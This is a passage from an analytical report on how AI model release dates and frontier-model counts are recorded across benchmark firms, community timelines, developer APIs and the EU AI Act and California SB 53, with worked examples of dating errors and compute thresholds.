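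| Companies on 17 July | 6 | 3 |

Moonshot was the only company to join Anthropic and OpenAI at 55. Even the early June figure depends on rounding, because GPT-5.5 scored 54.8 before rounding. Without rounding, the number of companies rose from one to three.

Counting the companies within ten points of the best score gives another result. The best score in early June was 56, so the cutoff would have been 46, which would have included Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The count would then have risen from at least three companies to six. The number of companies close to the top did increase, but the rise from two to six overstates the increase because a fixed cutoff ignores how far ahead the leader was at each date.

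The launch dates and the unchanged first place do not depend on the line. However, how long Fable 5 held first place depends on whether a model has to be available, because Anthropic shut it off from 12 June to about 1 July. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first but described Claude Opus 4.8 as the best model that people could use. A ranking limited to available models would have changed leader twice before the eight days began.

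First place changed again a week after the article. *Opus 5* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 61 and called it "effectively tied" with Fable 5. By September, Artificial Analysis had rescored the three GPT-5.6 models at 47, 42 and 38 on version 4.3. Applying the July cutoff to the September scores would have excluded both GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 from the count of frontier launches.

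### The Progress Index

The firm launched the Progress Index on the same day as version 5 to measure capability over time on one continuous scale. Artificial Analysis calculates it with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. In the simplest form of the method, the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two:

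P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units higher.

This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, provided some models took both. Suppose a model answers 88% of an old test correctly and 50% of a new one. The new test is then two units harder. If a later model takes only the new test and gets 73%, it is one unit better than the first model and would probably have scored about 95% on the old test.

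The firm now uses the Progress Index to chart capability over time. It also uses fixed Progress Index scores, instead of Intelligence Index scores, to chart how the price of a given level of ability has fallen. Each model appears once, at its best effort level, which removes the duplicate rows. But the charts still place models by release date, so any error in that date remains.

A cutoff on this scale should be a more stable way to define frontier releases than a cutoff of 50 points on the Intelligence Index. The scale's main weakness is the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, six different models held the top scores on the nine tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led on command-line work, although it was 12 points behind the leader overall. If the firm adds more tests of one skill, models good at it will probably rise, and earlier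 scores may change when the firm recalculates the scale. The scale is only at version 1, so it is too early to tell whether it will last longer than the scores it is meant to connect.

### Testing before release

Some developers give Artificial Analysis access to their models before launch. The firm helped Anthropic evaluate Claude Opus 5 before its release on 24 July and published the score that day. It published results for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day OpenAI announced the model and before most customers could use it.

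A model that Artificial Analysis can't test early goes without a score for a while, which can affect which model appears to hold a record. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Anthropic's model ranked first while the firm was still testing OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. If the missing score is higher, a list ordered by when scores were published shows two successive records, but a list ordered by when models were released may show only one, because the model scored later could have been released first.

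Early access can also lead the firm to categorize a model prematurely. When version 5 launched, the firm named Kimi K3.1 Pro the best open-weights model, with a score of 46, although Moonshot had not yet released the weights. That put open models 12 points behind the leader. The best model that people could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind.

A compiler can reduce these problems by recording when each score first appeared and waiting a few weeks before counting releases from a recent period. Waiting won't help with restricted models that the firm never gets to test. Their scores depend on the developer's cooperation, so a missing score isn't evidence that a model was below the frontier.

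## Community timelines and the timestamps they copy

Bloggers, volunteers and software companies also keep free lists of AI models. Few of them record launches as they happen. They mostly take dates from model names, API timestamps and one another's lists, so the same mistake can appear in several lists.

The lists also differ in what they include. LLM Gateway, which sells access to many developers' models through a single API, listed 11 new models for the first nine days of October 2026 in *When every LLM was released*. The software company DemandSphere tracks only "frontier reasoning models", and its *Changelog* had four for October by the 8th. Only Claude Haiku 5.5 and Mistral Large 4 were on both lists. Four of the other nine models on LLM Gateway's list generate images or video. DemandSphere's other two were Kolibri-1, a small downloadable model from the German company Aleph Alpha, and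 Beam, which had only a waitlist.

### What five lists record

*Models.dev* is a registry that anyone can add to. The developers of SST, an open-source programming framework, created it and use it in their own coding tool. Alan Thompson, who runs the website LifeArchitect.ai, keeps the *Models Table*, which lists more than 800 language models. Willison's *239 posts tagged “llm-release”* are dated blog posts, and many describe a model that Willison had just tried. The table compares these three with the two company lists.

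| List | What gets in | Date recorded | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models.dev | models that a hosting company offers | first public release, and latest update | anyone can propose a change |
| Models Table | language models, including unreleased ones | month of announcement | a notes field, but none for changes |
| Willison's tag | models Willison writes about | day of the post | notes inside the post |
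| LLM Gateway | models it sells access to | developer's release, and day added | staff follow developers' announcements |
| DemandSphere | frontier reasoning models | launch, sometimes also general availability | public log with reasons |

Models.dev has the clearest definition, "first public release date", but its automated check only confirms that each entry has the required fields in the right format, not that the date is correct. If a contributor copied the example file and forgot to change its date, 19 February 2025, the entry would still pass.

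A copy of the registry from around March 2026 contains errors of this kind. In five entries, for four Nvidia models and one Microsoft model, the release date is the first day of the month in which the model's training data ends. All five have the same "last updated" date, 5 September 2025, so one contributor probably filled in the release dates from the training cutoffs. Thompson lists three of the five under 2025, while the registry has them in 2024. Three of the Nvidia models share the date 1 January 2024, which would create a false cluster in a count of releases by date.

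Models.dev also keeps a separate file for each company that hosts a model. Nvidia's folder includes models from Microsoft and MiniMax, so someone who counts files may count the same model several times. The "last updated" field holds only the latest update, so a model with three updates loses the dates of the first two.

The Models Table gives only the month, which is enough for monthly counts but not for measuring gaps in days. It handles unreleased models better than most lists because a column marks each model as publicly accessible, shown only in a video or scripted demo, or never released. Thompson also lists "o3-preview" in 2024 and o3 in 2025 separately, which avoids treating OpenAI's December announcement and April release as one event.

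Willison's posts can come long after a release. His post on Hermes 3, a Nous Research model, is dated 4 November 2024, but the model came out in August. Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models have two posts, one from 25 September, when Meta released them, and one from 13 November, after Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, added support for them. Counting posts would therefore count this release twice.

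LLM Gateway lists 8 models from 2023, 49 from 2024 and 186 from 2025. These totals overstate the growth in releases because the company lists models it can offer now, and developers have withdrawn many of the older ones. A catalogue like this can still help someone find a recent release.

DemandSphere has the strictest written policy. It uses other lists to discover new models, then looks for confirmation from the developer. It did not add Moonshot's Kimi K2.8 Preview, dated 11 September 2026, until 30 September because it could not confirm it earlier. Anyone using its list to count September releases in mid-September would have missed the model.

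DemandSphere also publishes its reasons for leaving models out. It excluded DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 as a refresh of a model it already listed, although the update gained 5.9 points on Epoch AI's index. On 3 September, it decided to give restricted models their own entries. Some of the growth in its list could therefore come from the new rule, but readers can see in the log when the rule changed.

Some volunteer-edited lists define a model's release date as the day documentation of its architecture first came out. This definition suits older models such as BERT, which Google introduced in a research paper. OpenAI has not published the architecture of GPT-5, so for models like it the editors in practice use the launch date.

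### Dates inside model names

List makers can copy the date in a model's technical name without looking for an announcement. Some of Epoch AI's wrong dates probably came from such names, and Anthropic's names from late 2025 show how much the error can vary.

| Model | Date in the name | Release | Days early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 29 Sep 2025 | 0 |
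| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 Oct 2025 | 15 Oct 2025 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 Nov 2025 | 24 Nov 2025 | 23 |

Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 sixteen days after Sonnet 4.5, but the dates in the models' names are only two days apart. A timeline that takes its dates from the names would make the two releases look like a cluster. Shifting every date by the same amount would not fix this, because the date in Sonnet 4.5's name is correct and the date in Haiku 4.5's name is two weeks early.

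The *Release and retirement timeline* on the website changelogs.info dates all four models in the table by the timestamps in their names. It does the same for Claude 3 Opus, so its date matches Epoch AI's wrong one. Both dates probably come from the model's name, so neither confirms the other.

changelogs.info is less accurate for newer model names such as claude-opus-4-6, which contain no date. It lists Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as released together on 24 March 2026, although Anthropic released them twelve days apart, on 5 and 17 February. The March date may be the day someone added both models to the data.

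Even a correct date in a model name can be ambiguous, because developers use different formats. Google released gemini-exp-1121 on 21 November, so its digits give the month and day. Mistral released pixtral-large-2411 in November 2024, so its digits give the year and month. A program that reads these dates needs a separate rule for each developer.

On 9 October 2026, the newest model listed on LLM Gateway was Reka Edge 2603, with a release date of that day. If Reka uses the same format as Mistral, 2603 means March 2026. Either Reka released the model seven months after the date in its name, or LLM Gateway listed an old model as new. The name isn't enough to tell which, but a discrepancy that large is a good reason to look for Reka's own announcement.

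### What API and repository timestamps measure

A program can collect timestamps from developers' own systems every day. These timestamps look more reliable than dates typed by hand, but fields with similar names have different meanings.

| Source | Field | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | `created_at` | when Anthropic released the model, or a placeholder |
| OpenAI's API | `created` | when OpenAI created the model |
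| Hugging Face | `created_at` | when someone created the repository |

Anthropic's *List Models* defines its timestamp field as the time of release, but the field may hold "an epoch value" if the release date is unknown. Here "epoch" means the moment from which a computer system counts time, commonly 1 January 1970, and does not refer to Epoch AI. A person would easily spot such a date, but a program that calculates gaps between releases might not reject it.

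Anthropic's documentation also shows that dates in sample responses are too unreliable to copy. The current sample dates Claude Opus 5.5 to 21 September 2026, one day before its launch. It also gives this active model a deprecation date in 2019, so at least some of the values are placeholders. An older sample dates Claude Sonnet 4 to 19 February 2025, three months before its release. That date appears in the model ID of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so someone probably updated the model's name in the sample without changing the date.

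Anthropic's list omits retired models unless the user asks for them, so a researcher who downloads the default list once will miss part of the company's history. Downloading it every day is better, because the day a model first appears is evidence of when API access began, whatever date the list gives.

OpenAI's *Models* describes `created` as the time when the company created the model, in seconds since the start of 1970. OpenAI could create a model in its system days or months before customers can use it, so the field is weak evidence of a release date, even though it is precise to the second.

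Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* defines `created_at` as the date when someone created the repository, the online folder that holds a model's files. It also notes that the site began storing creation dates on 2 March 2022, so every older repository has that date. In a table of model repositories on Hugging Face, seven consecutive add-ons for BERT have the same creation time, 23:29:04 on 2 March 2022. Hugging Face's *spaces of the week* has the same problem with demonstration apps, and features several on 18 October 2021 whose creation timestamps are four months later.

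A count of repositories by creation date would show an enormous burst of releases on 2 March 2022. The simplest remedy is to read that date as "on or before 2 March 2022" and leave those models out of any calculation of gaps.

Repository dates after March 2022 can also mislead. A developer can create a repository privately and make it public later, or publish the page before the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. According to DemandSphere, Z.ai's repository for GLM-5.3 was still a placeholder on 27 August 2026, and the weights arrived on the 28th. DemandSphere found 141 weight files totalling 756 gigabytes, though some news coverage on the 28th reported that nothing had come out.

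The history of changes to a repository is better evidence than its creation date. With Hugging Face's Python library, one line retrieves the time and description of each change:

`[(c.created_at, c.title) for c in HfApi().list_repo_commits("zai-org/GLM-5.3")]`

The date of the change that added the weight files is the earliest possible weights date. The actual date could be later if the repository was private at the time. The owner can also merge all past changes into one, and Hugging Face warns that nobody can recover the separate entries afterwards. A compiler who needs the weights date should therefore save the change history soon after a release.

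### False clusters on the first of the month

A program generates the timeline on changelogs.info from the "released" field in the site's model data. The timeline lists 93 releases from March 2024 to March 2026, and 37 of them fall on the first day of a month, compared with about three expected by chance. Whoever entered the dates probably knew only the month in many cases and used the 1st, much as Epoch AI uses the 15th.

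Four of these dates are 1 December 2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and Google released Gemini 3 Flash on 17 December. The third model, Mistral's Devstral Small 2, has only the year and month in its technical name. Models.dev lists the fourth, Z.ai's GLM-5 Turbo, under 16 March 2026, so it may not belong in 2025.

Another six models share the date 1 March 2026, although their actual release dates span at least 92 days. They include DeepSeek V3.2, released on 1 December 2025; Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026; and the chat version of GPT-5.3, released on 3 March 2026. DeepSeek V3.2 is the only one of the ten models in the December and March clusters that certainly came out on 1 December, yet it appears in the March cluster.

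These false clusters affect measurements of the gaps between releases more than monthly counts. Moving GPT-5.2 from 11 to 1 December leaves it in the right month but changes the gaps before and after it. Moving DeepSeek V3.2 from December to March makes both measures wrong.

### A dashboard that runs one day early

The *AI Model Release Dashboard* from Evertune, another software company, has a more regular error: it dates several releases one day early. It lists GPT-5 on 6 August 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 28 September and GPT-5.4 on 4 March 2026. It also lists Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 16 December and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image on 25 February, but the web addresses of the news articles it links to contain the dates 17 December and 26 February.

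A mistake in research would be unlikely to produce the same one-day difference for models from several developers. Time-zone conversion is a more likely cause. If a web page stores only a date, such as 17 December, its software may treat that as midnight in UTC, the international reference time. At that moment it is still 7 p.m. on 16 December in New York. A page that converts the time to New York's time zone before displaying it will print the 16th. In JavaScript, the main programming language for web pages, this line does exactly that:

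`new Date("2025-12-17").toLocaleDateString("en-US", {timeZone: "America/New_York"})`

The result is 12/16/2025. To prevent the error, the programmer can keep the date as plain text or display it in UTC.

The next table compares the effects of this error with those of rounding to the first of the month. The changelogs.info dates for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 come from the models' names, each of which happens to contain the first of a month.

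| Model, 2025 | Release | changelogs.info | Evertune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 Oct | 1 Oct | 14 Oct |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov | 1 Nov | 23 Nov |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec | 1 Dec | 10 Dec |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 Dec | 1 Dec | 16 Dec |
| Gaps in days | 40, 17, 6 | 31, 30, 0 | 40, 17, 6 |

Evertune's dates are all one day early, so the gaps between them are still correct. But if someone combined its list with one that has the correct dates, a program that treats each pair of name and date as a separate release would count GPT-5.2 twice, on 10 and 11 December, adding an extra release and a one-day gap. The error also moves a release into the previous month if the launch was on the 1st.

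Adding a day to every row would not fully repair the dashboard. Evertune dates Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 to 8 July 2025, 47 days after Anthropic released them, and time zones can't explain that gap. It also dates Mistral's Pixtral Large to 6 November 2024, while changelogs.info has 1 November. Willison wrote on 18 November that the model was "new today", and found it both on Hugging Face and in Mistral's API. All three dates differ, so a majority vote can't settle the question, and an average would be meaningless. Willison's date is the best of the three because he checked at the time.

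### When several lists agree

Agreement between lists is good evidence for a date only if the compilers found it independently. Suppose each compiler gets a date wrong 10% of the time. If five compilers work independently, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000, and they would still have to choose the same wrong date to agree. If four of them copy the fifth, the chance is 1 in 10, but a reader can't tell this from the matching lists alone.

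Shared mistakes are the best sign of copying. DemandSphere found two pricing directories with pages for "GPT-5.6 Terra Pro", including a price and a release date of 9 July 2026. OpenAI's documentation listed no such model, and the price was the same as for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Terra. Two people are very unlikely to invent the same model independently, so one directory probably copied the other, or both copied a third.

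DemandSphere had also made copying errors. In September 2026 it compared its 18 OpenAI entries with OpenAI's documentation and found mistakes in nine. The mistakes were in prices, the amount of text a model can process, and training cutoffs, not release dates, but they show how easily wrong figures spread when people rely on directories that look authoritative.

LLM Gateway lists GLM 5.3 Fast among its October releases, but DemandSphere found it in only one other company's timeline and could not confirm it with Z.ai. LLM Gateway offers the model to customers, which is some evidence that it exists. The missing announcement is a reason to mark the date as uncertain, but not to delete the model.

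To confirm a date independently, a compiler needs at least two records from separate observations of the same event. These could include the developer's dated announcement, a post by an outsider who used the model that day, or a saved copy of the API's model list. A news article that only repeats the announcement adds little, although its date shows that the announcement had appeared by then. The records also have to concern the same kind of access, since an announcement in April can't confirm an API date in June.

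Developers' own records can also be misleading about dates. An entry dated 13 August 2025 in Anthropic's *Release Notes* recommends that customers move to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out on 29 September, so Anthropic must have edited the entry later. Someone who used the first mention of Sonnet 4.5 in the notes as its release date would be 47 days too early. Using a copy of the notes saved in August would have avoided this mistake.

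Outside observers can misidentify a model even when they test it directly. In August 2026, an anonymous model called ox-alpha was available to outsiders. DemandSphere reported that it was probably GLM-5.3, because it split text into pieces the same way as GLM-5.3 in all 30 tests. Z.ai then revealed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash, a separate model in the same family.

If no source gives the exact day, a compiler can record the earliest and latest possible dates. Suppose a model is missing from an API list saved on 3 June, and a user describes trying it through the API on 6 June. API access therefore began between 3 and 6 June. Recording that range lets anyone who calculates gaps between dates see how much the result depends on the exact day.

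## Release and frontier in European and Californian law

A law that imposes duties on developers has to specify when those duties start, whereas a tracker can leave its release date undefined, as Artificial Analysis seems to. Under the European Union's AI Act, many duties start when a developer places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a developer to publish a report before it deploys a frontier model.

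The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the definition of placing a model on the market or the computation threshold for the most capable models.

### The European release date

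Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a model's release is a single event. A model is placed on the market when someone first makes it available in the EU. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list ways a model can be placed on the EU market, including through an API, a public download, a chatbot or a phone app. Only the first time a model is made available there counts as placing it on the market. If OpenAI offered GPT-5 Pro to European subscribers from August 2025, adding it to the API that October was not a second placing. The release of Kimi K3's weights was not one either if Europeans could already use the model in Moonshot's app.

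This is close to the date of first public use, but there are three differences:

- **Restricted access can count.** The list includes copying a model onto a customer's own computers, so one customer may be enough. Claude Mythos Preview was probably on the EU market once any invited partner there could use it. OpenAI's December 2024 call for o3 testers probably would not have counted, because the Act excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before launch.
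- **Internal use can count.** A model that no outsider can use directly is on the market if the developer needs it to provide a service to others, or if its use affects people's rights in the EU. No tracker covered so far would record such a model.
- **Only the EU matters.** A model that launches in the United States in March and in Europe in May has a May date. If another company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the product's launch can also place the model on the market.

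Developers must record a model's release date, but they don't necessarily have to publish it. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires the date in the documentation for companies that build on the model. Prighter's *Annex XI*, an unofficial copy of another part of the EU AI Act, also requires it in the technical file that regulators can request.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the model's training data, and these summaries are the more promising source for a dataset. They follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The template appears to include a field for the date the model was placed on the EU market. If so, the summaries are a public source of legal release dates, although a developer can use one summary for several versions.

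### When a new version is still the same model

The guidelines treat nearly everything a developer builds from one pre-training run as one model. Pre-training is the main training run, which uses a large amount of data to give a model its general abilities. The model's lifecycle starts with that run and includes any later development by the same developer, before or after launch.

This rule merges more releases than any of the informal rules for point releases. OpenAI's seven version numbers from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 could count as anywhere from one to seven models under EU law, depending on how many pre-training runs they came from, which cannot be determined from names or benchmark scores. DeepSeek's retrained V4-Flash-0731 is the same model as the April preview if DeepSeek continued from the earlier run, but a new one if DeepSeek repeated the pre-training.

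The rule also affects deadlines. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and this later deadline covers the model's whole lifecycle. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August, after the cutoff. If both came from the same pre-training run, the later deadline also applies to Opus 4.1.

Smaller models in a family are harder to classify. Developers often make them by distillation, in which a new model learns from a larger one's outputs. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so they define "model" broadly. It is still unclear whether a distilled model with a large training run of its own belongs to the larger model's lifecycle.

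The Commission's guidelines set out how it will enforce the Act, but they do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines are dated 18 July 2025, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gives 18 July 2026 as the publication date for guidelines on the same subject. The later date could be a mistake or refer to a revised version, so a compiler should check for a newer text before relying on the 2025 wording.

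### The one-third test for outsiders

Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model ("provider" is the Act's term for whoever is legally responsible) if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵.

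Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final text explicitly limits this test to changes made by someone other than the original developer. If the original developer uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to improve that model, the result counts as the same model, but a customer who uses as many creates a new model and becomes its provider. This distinction is odd for a release dataset, since the two modified models could be equally different from the original. It makes more sense for assigning responsibility, because the original developer can't be expected to foresee the effects of someone else's training.

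Often a company that modifies a model doesn't know how much computation the original used and can't estimate it. The test then uses a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models. In the example above, the cutoff would fall from 2 × 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the company would become a provider after about a sixth as much training.

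In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects companies to modify models enough to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Their duties would mostly cover the modification, but if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too.

### Europe's 10²⁵ threshold

The AI Act's nearest equivalent to a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent.

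The European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This presumption is a compute rule, but the capability standard behind it resembles a band rule. A developer can argue that its model is well behind the best ones despite the computation used to train it, and the Commission expects the required level of capability to rise over time. The developer cannot cite safeguards as an argument, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still has the risk they are meant to control.

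A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. The Commission expects developers to estimate the computation they will use before pre-training starts, so a notification can be due before the model exists and long before its release.

Under Recital 111, the total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as pre-training. If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission's guidelines count the computation for all 100. They exclude failed experiments, safety tests and the training of a larger model from which a smaller one was distilled. A distilled model can therefore fall below the threshold even though its abilities depend on a much larger training run.

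Developers' estimates of the operations they used only need to be accurate to within 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ could have used almost 1.2 × 10²⁵.

### California's 10²⁶ threshold

SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a model that starts below the threshold can become a frontier model through updates.

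All ten models in the earlier example of Epoch AI's frontier flag are above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold on Epoch AI's estimates, but only Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 are above California's 10²⁶ threshold. Epoch AI's lower estimate for GPT-4.5 would put it below California's threshold. The estimate for GPT-5 is also below it, but is too uncertain for outsiders to tell whether the model met California's definition.

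The duty most relevant to a list of releases is to publish a transparency report. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer must do so when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. According to the bill analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53* file, the report must come before deployment. The report's date is therefore the earliest day the developer could legally have deployed the model, which may not be the day it did. Every frontier developer has this duty, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional ones.

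As signed in September 2025, the Act appears to define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model appears to be exempt. On that reading, a closed test like the one for o3 would not be a deployment, but it probably would be a deployment to give partners a model to find flaws in their own software, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

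The Act does not appear to define "substantially modified", which is the larger gap for anyone counting updates. The EU defines "substantial modification" only for AI systems, meaning products built on models, and not for the models themselves. The California Legislature's digest of SB 53 also describes an older state law that requires developers to document training data before they make a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, publicly available to Californians. One update could therefore trigger duties under both state laws or only one.

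### One model with two point releases

Suppose a developer trains a model called Alder 1 and releases it in the EU and California in March 2026. It then makes Alder 1.1 with a large amount of reinforcement learning, and Alder 1.2 with a small amount of tuning. All three come from the same pre-training run.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Total operations | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 1 | 1 March | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | placed on the market | no report, below 10²⁶ |
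| Alder 1.1 | 1 June | 1.10 × 10²⁶ | same model | report, now above 10²⁶ |
| Alder 1.2 | 1 September | 1.11 × 10²⁶ | same model | report if "substantially modified" |

The model has three releases in a list of snapshots, one under EU law, and one or two under Californian law. EU law also required a notification before training. The EU release is in March and the first Californian one is in June, so the model's release date depends on which law is used.

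The Californian count rises to between one and three if Alder 1 starts above 10²⁶, because both updates would then depend on the undefined phrase. Computation alone is a poor test of whether a change is substantial, since a small amount of tuning can remove a model's safeguards or make it much better at a dangerous task. A developer could still argue that a 1% increase in computation is never substantial. The Commission's one-third figure doesn't settle the question, because it applies only under EU law and only to those who modify another developer's model. Even Alder 1.1, which used about 22% more computation than Alder 1, would fall below that figure.

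The EU count is more certain, but only if courts uphold the guidelines and the three versions share a pre-training run. A dataset of legal events would need a field for that run, which developers rarely disclose. Until they do, it is better to record each snapshot and put its legal status in a separate column, marked as uncertain where necessary.

### Fixed thresholds and moving thresholds

As developers train models with more computation, a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the EU threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used fifty times the threshold.

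Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning projected how many models this would bring in. Their forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* starts with the world's total computation for AI and divides it among models:

1. Total computation for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two growth rates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
2. Developers use 40% of it to train models they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
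3. The largest model each year takes between 5% and 50% of that training computation.
4. The rest follows the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when roughly 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

Kumar and Manning ran the forecast 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median results, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first two rows are running totals, while the third counts only models new that year.

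| Threshold | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 10²⁵, total | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| above 10²⁶, total | 0 (0–0) | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| within a factor of ten of the largest, new | 31 (23–39) | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

By the medians, about 22 models cross the EU threshold in 2025 and 48 in 2028. About 15 cross the moving threshold each year over that period.

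Early counts are close to the forecast. Epoch AI counted 30 models above 10²⁵ in April 2025, and linear interpolation between the forecast's medians for the ends of 2024 and 2025 gives 29. For models above 10²⁶, both figures are two. But this comparison covers less than four months of a four-year forecast. Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count was inside its 90% interval, but they had fitted the method to data that included those years, which weakens the test.

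Later counts are harder to compare with the forecast because Epoch AI lacks computation estimates for many recent leading models. Its total could fall short of the forecast just because developers disclosed less.

The forecast also differs from a count of regulated models. It includes models that developers never offer in the EU, and it counts separately some database entries that EU law might treat as one model. It leaves out those who become providers by modifying someone else's model. Its database covers only notable models, so the medians are, if anything, probably too low, although this gap in coverage matters less near the frontier.

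A moving threshold would give regulators a steadier workload, but one company's training run could change another company's duties. Among the ten models in the Epoch AI example, the largest before February 2025 was Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest model would have been 3.8 × 10²⁴. The release of Grok 3 on 17 February would have raised it to 3.5 × 10²⁵. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a week later, used an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. It would have fallen just below the new threshold, but well above the old one.

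Kumar and Manning describe a version that avoids this surprise. The regulator would fix the threshold at the start of each three-month period, based on the largest model at that time, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have stayed in scope. The regulator would still need to know how much computation the largest model used, which is also a weakness of Epoch AI's ranking by computation.

The choice between a fixed and a moving threshold also depends on where the danger comes from. A fixed threshold is better if models become dangerous at a certain level of ability, because the release of a larger model doesn't make the earlier ones safer. If the main concern is new abilities that nobody has had time to study, a moving threshold makes more sense. The EU can combine the two, because the Commission has the power to raise the 10²⁵ threshold as technology changes, though it had not done so by late July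 2026.

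## Published figures for how often frontier models appear

Published counts differ widely even for the same year. For 2024, *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 12 flagship releases from seven companies. *Prompt Migration* (2025) cites another source's figure of 15 to 18 major releases. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) counts 55 releases from ten companies. Only six models set a record on Epoch AI's index that year.

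### Who stands behind each figure

Segreto compiled a list of 67 releases and checked the dates against companies' announcements and LLM Gateway's timeline. ARK used release dates from Artificial Analysis, which does not define "release date".

Keenable's software wrote this report in about seven minutes at a user's request, and Keenable does not vouch for its accuracy. The 223 releases come from a tracker kept by Mehmet Baykar, who is the original source of "one every 4.3 days". That figure is the 365 days of 2025 divided by 84 releases.

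SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tests a claim by Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI. Mollick argued that if AI helps to build better AI, releases should speed up, and that this seemed to be happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Two figures reported in the Chinese press come from other sources. 财闻's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026) reposts a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, in which the release cycle of US and Chinese models has averaged 44 days since April 2026, a third of its earlier length. The average gap would be far shorter if Nikkei had pooled releases from so many companies, so it probably measured the gaps separately for each company or model line and then averaged them. 新智元 made its own count of flagships, but its comparison of release gaps for OpenAI and Anthropic, 73 days in 2023 and 18 days in 2026, comes from an animation that spread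 on X.

Berjikly's *Still So Early* gives an average for "the three frontier labs" without a list or a rule. Berjikly also reports more than 250 new models in the first quarter of 2026. LMMarketCap's *Model Release Velocity*, which tracks models from all providers, lists 51 for the same months.

In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (2026), the venture investor Tunguz counted models in the Artificial Analysis catalogue. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, includes a table of releases with the clearest date rule among these sources. The table gives the month in which each model first became public through an API, a product or its weights.

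| Publisher | Companies | What counts | Period | Source of dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
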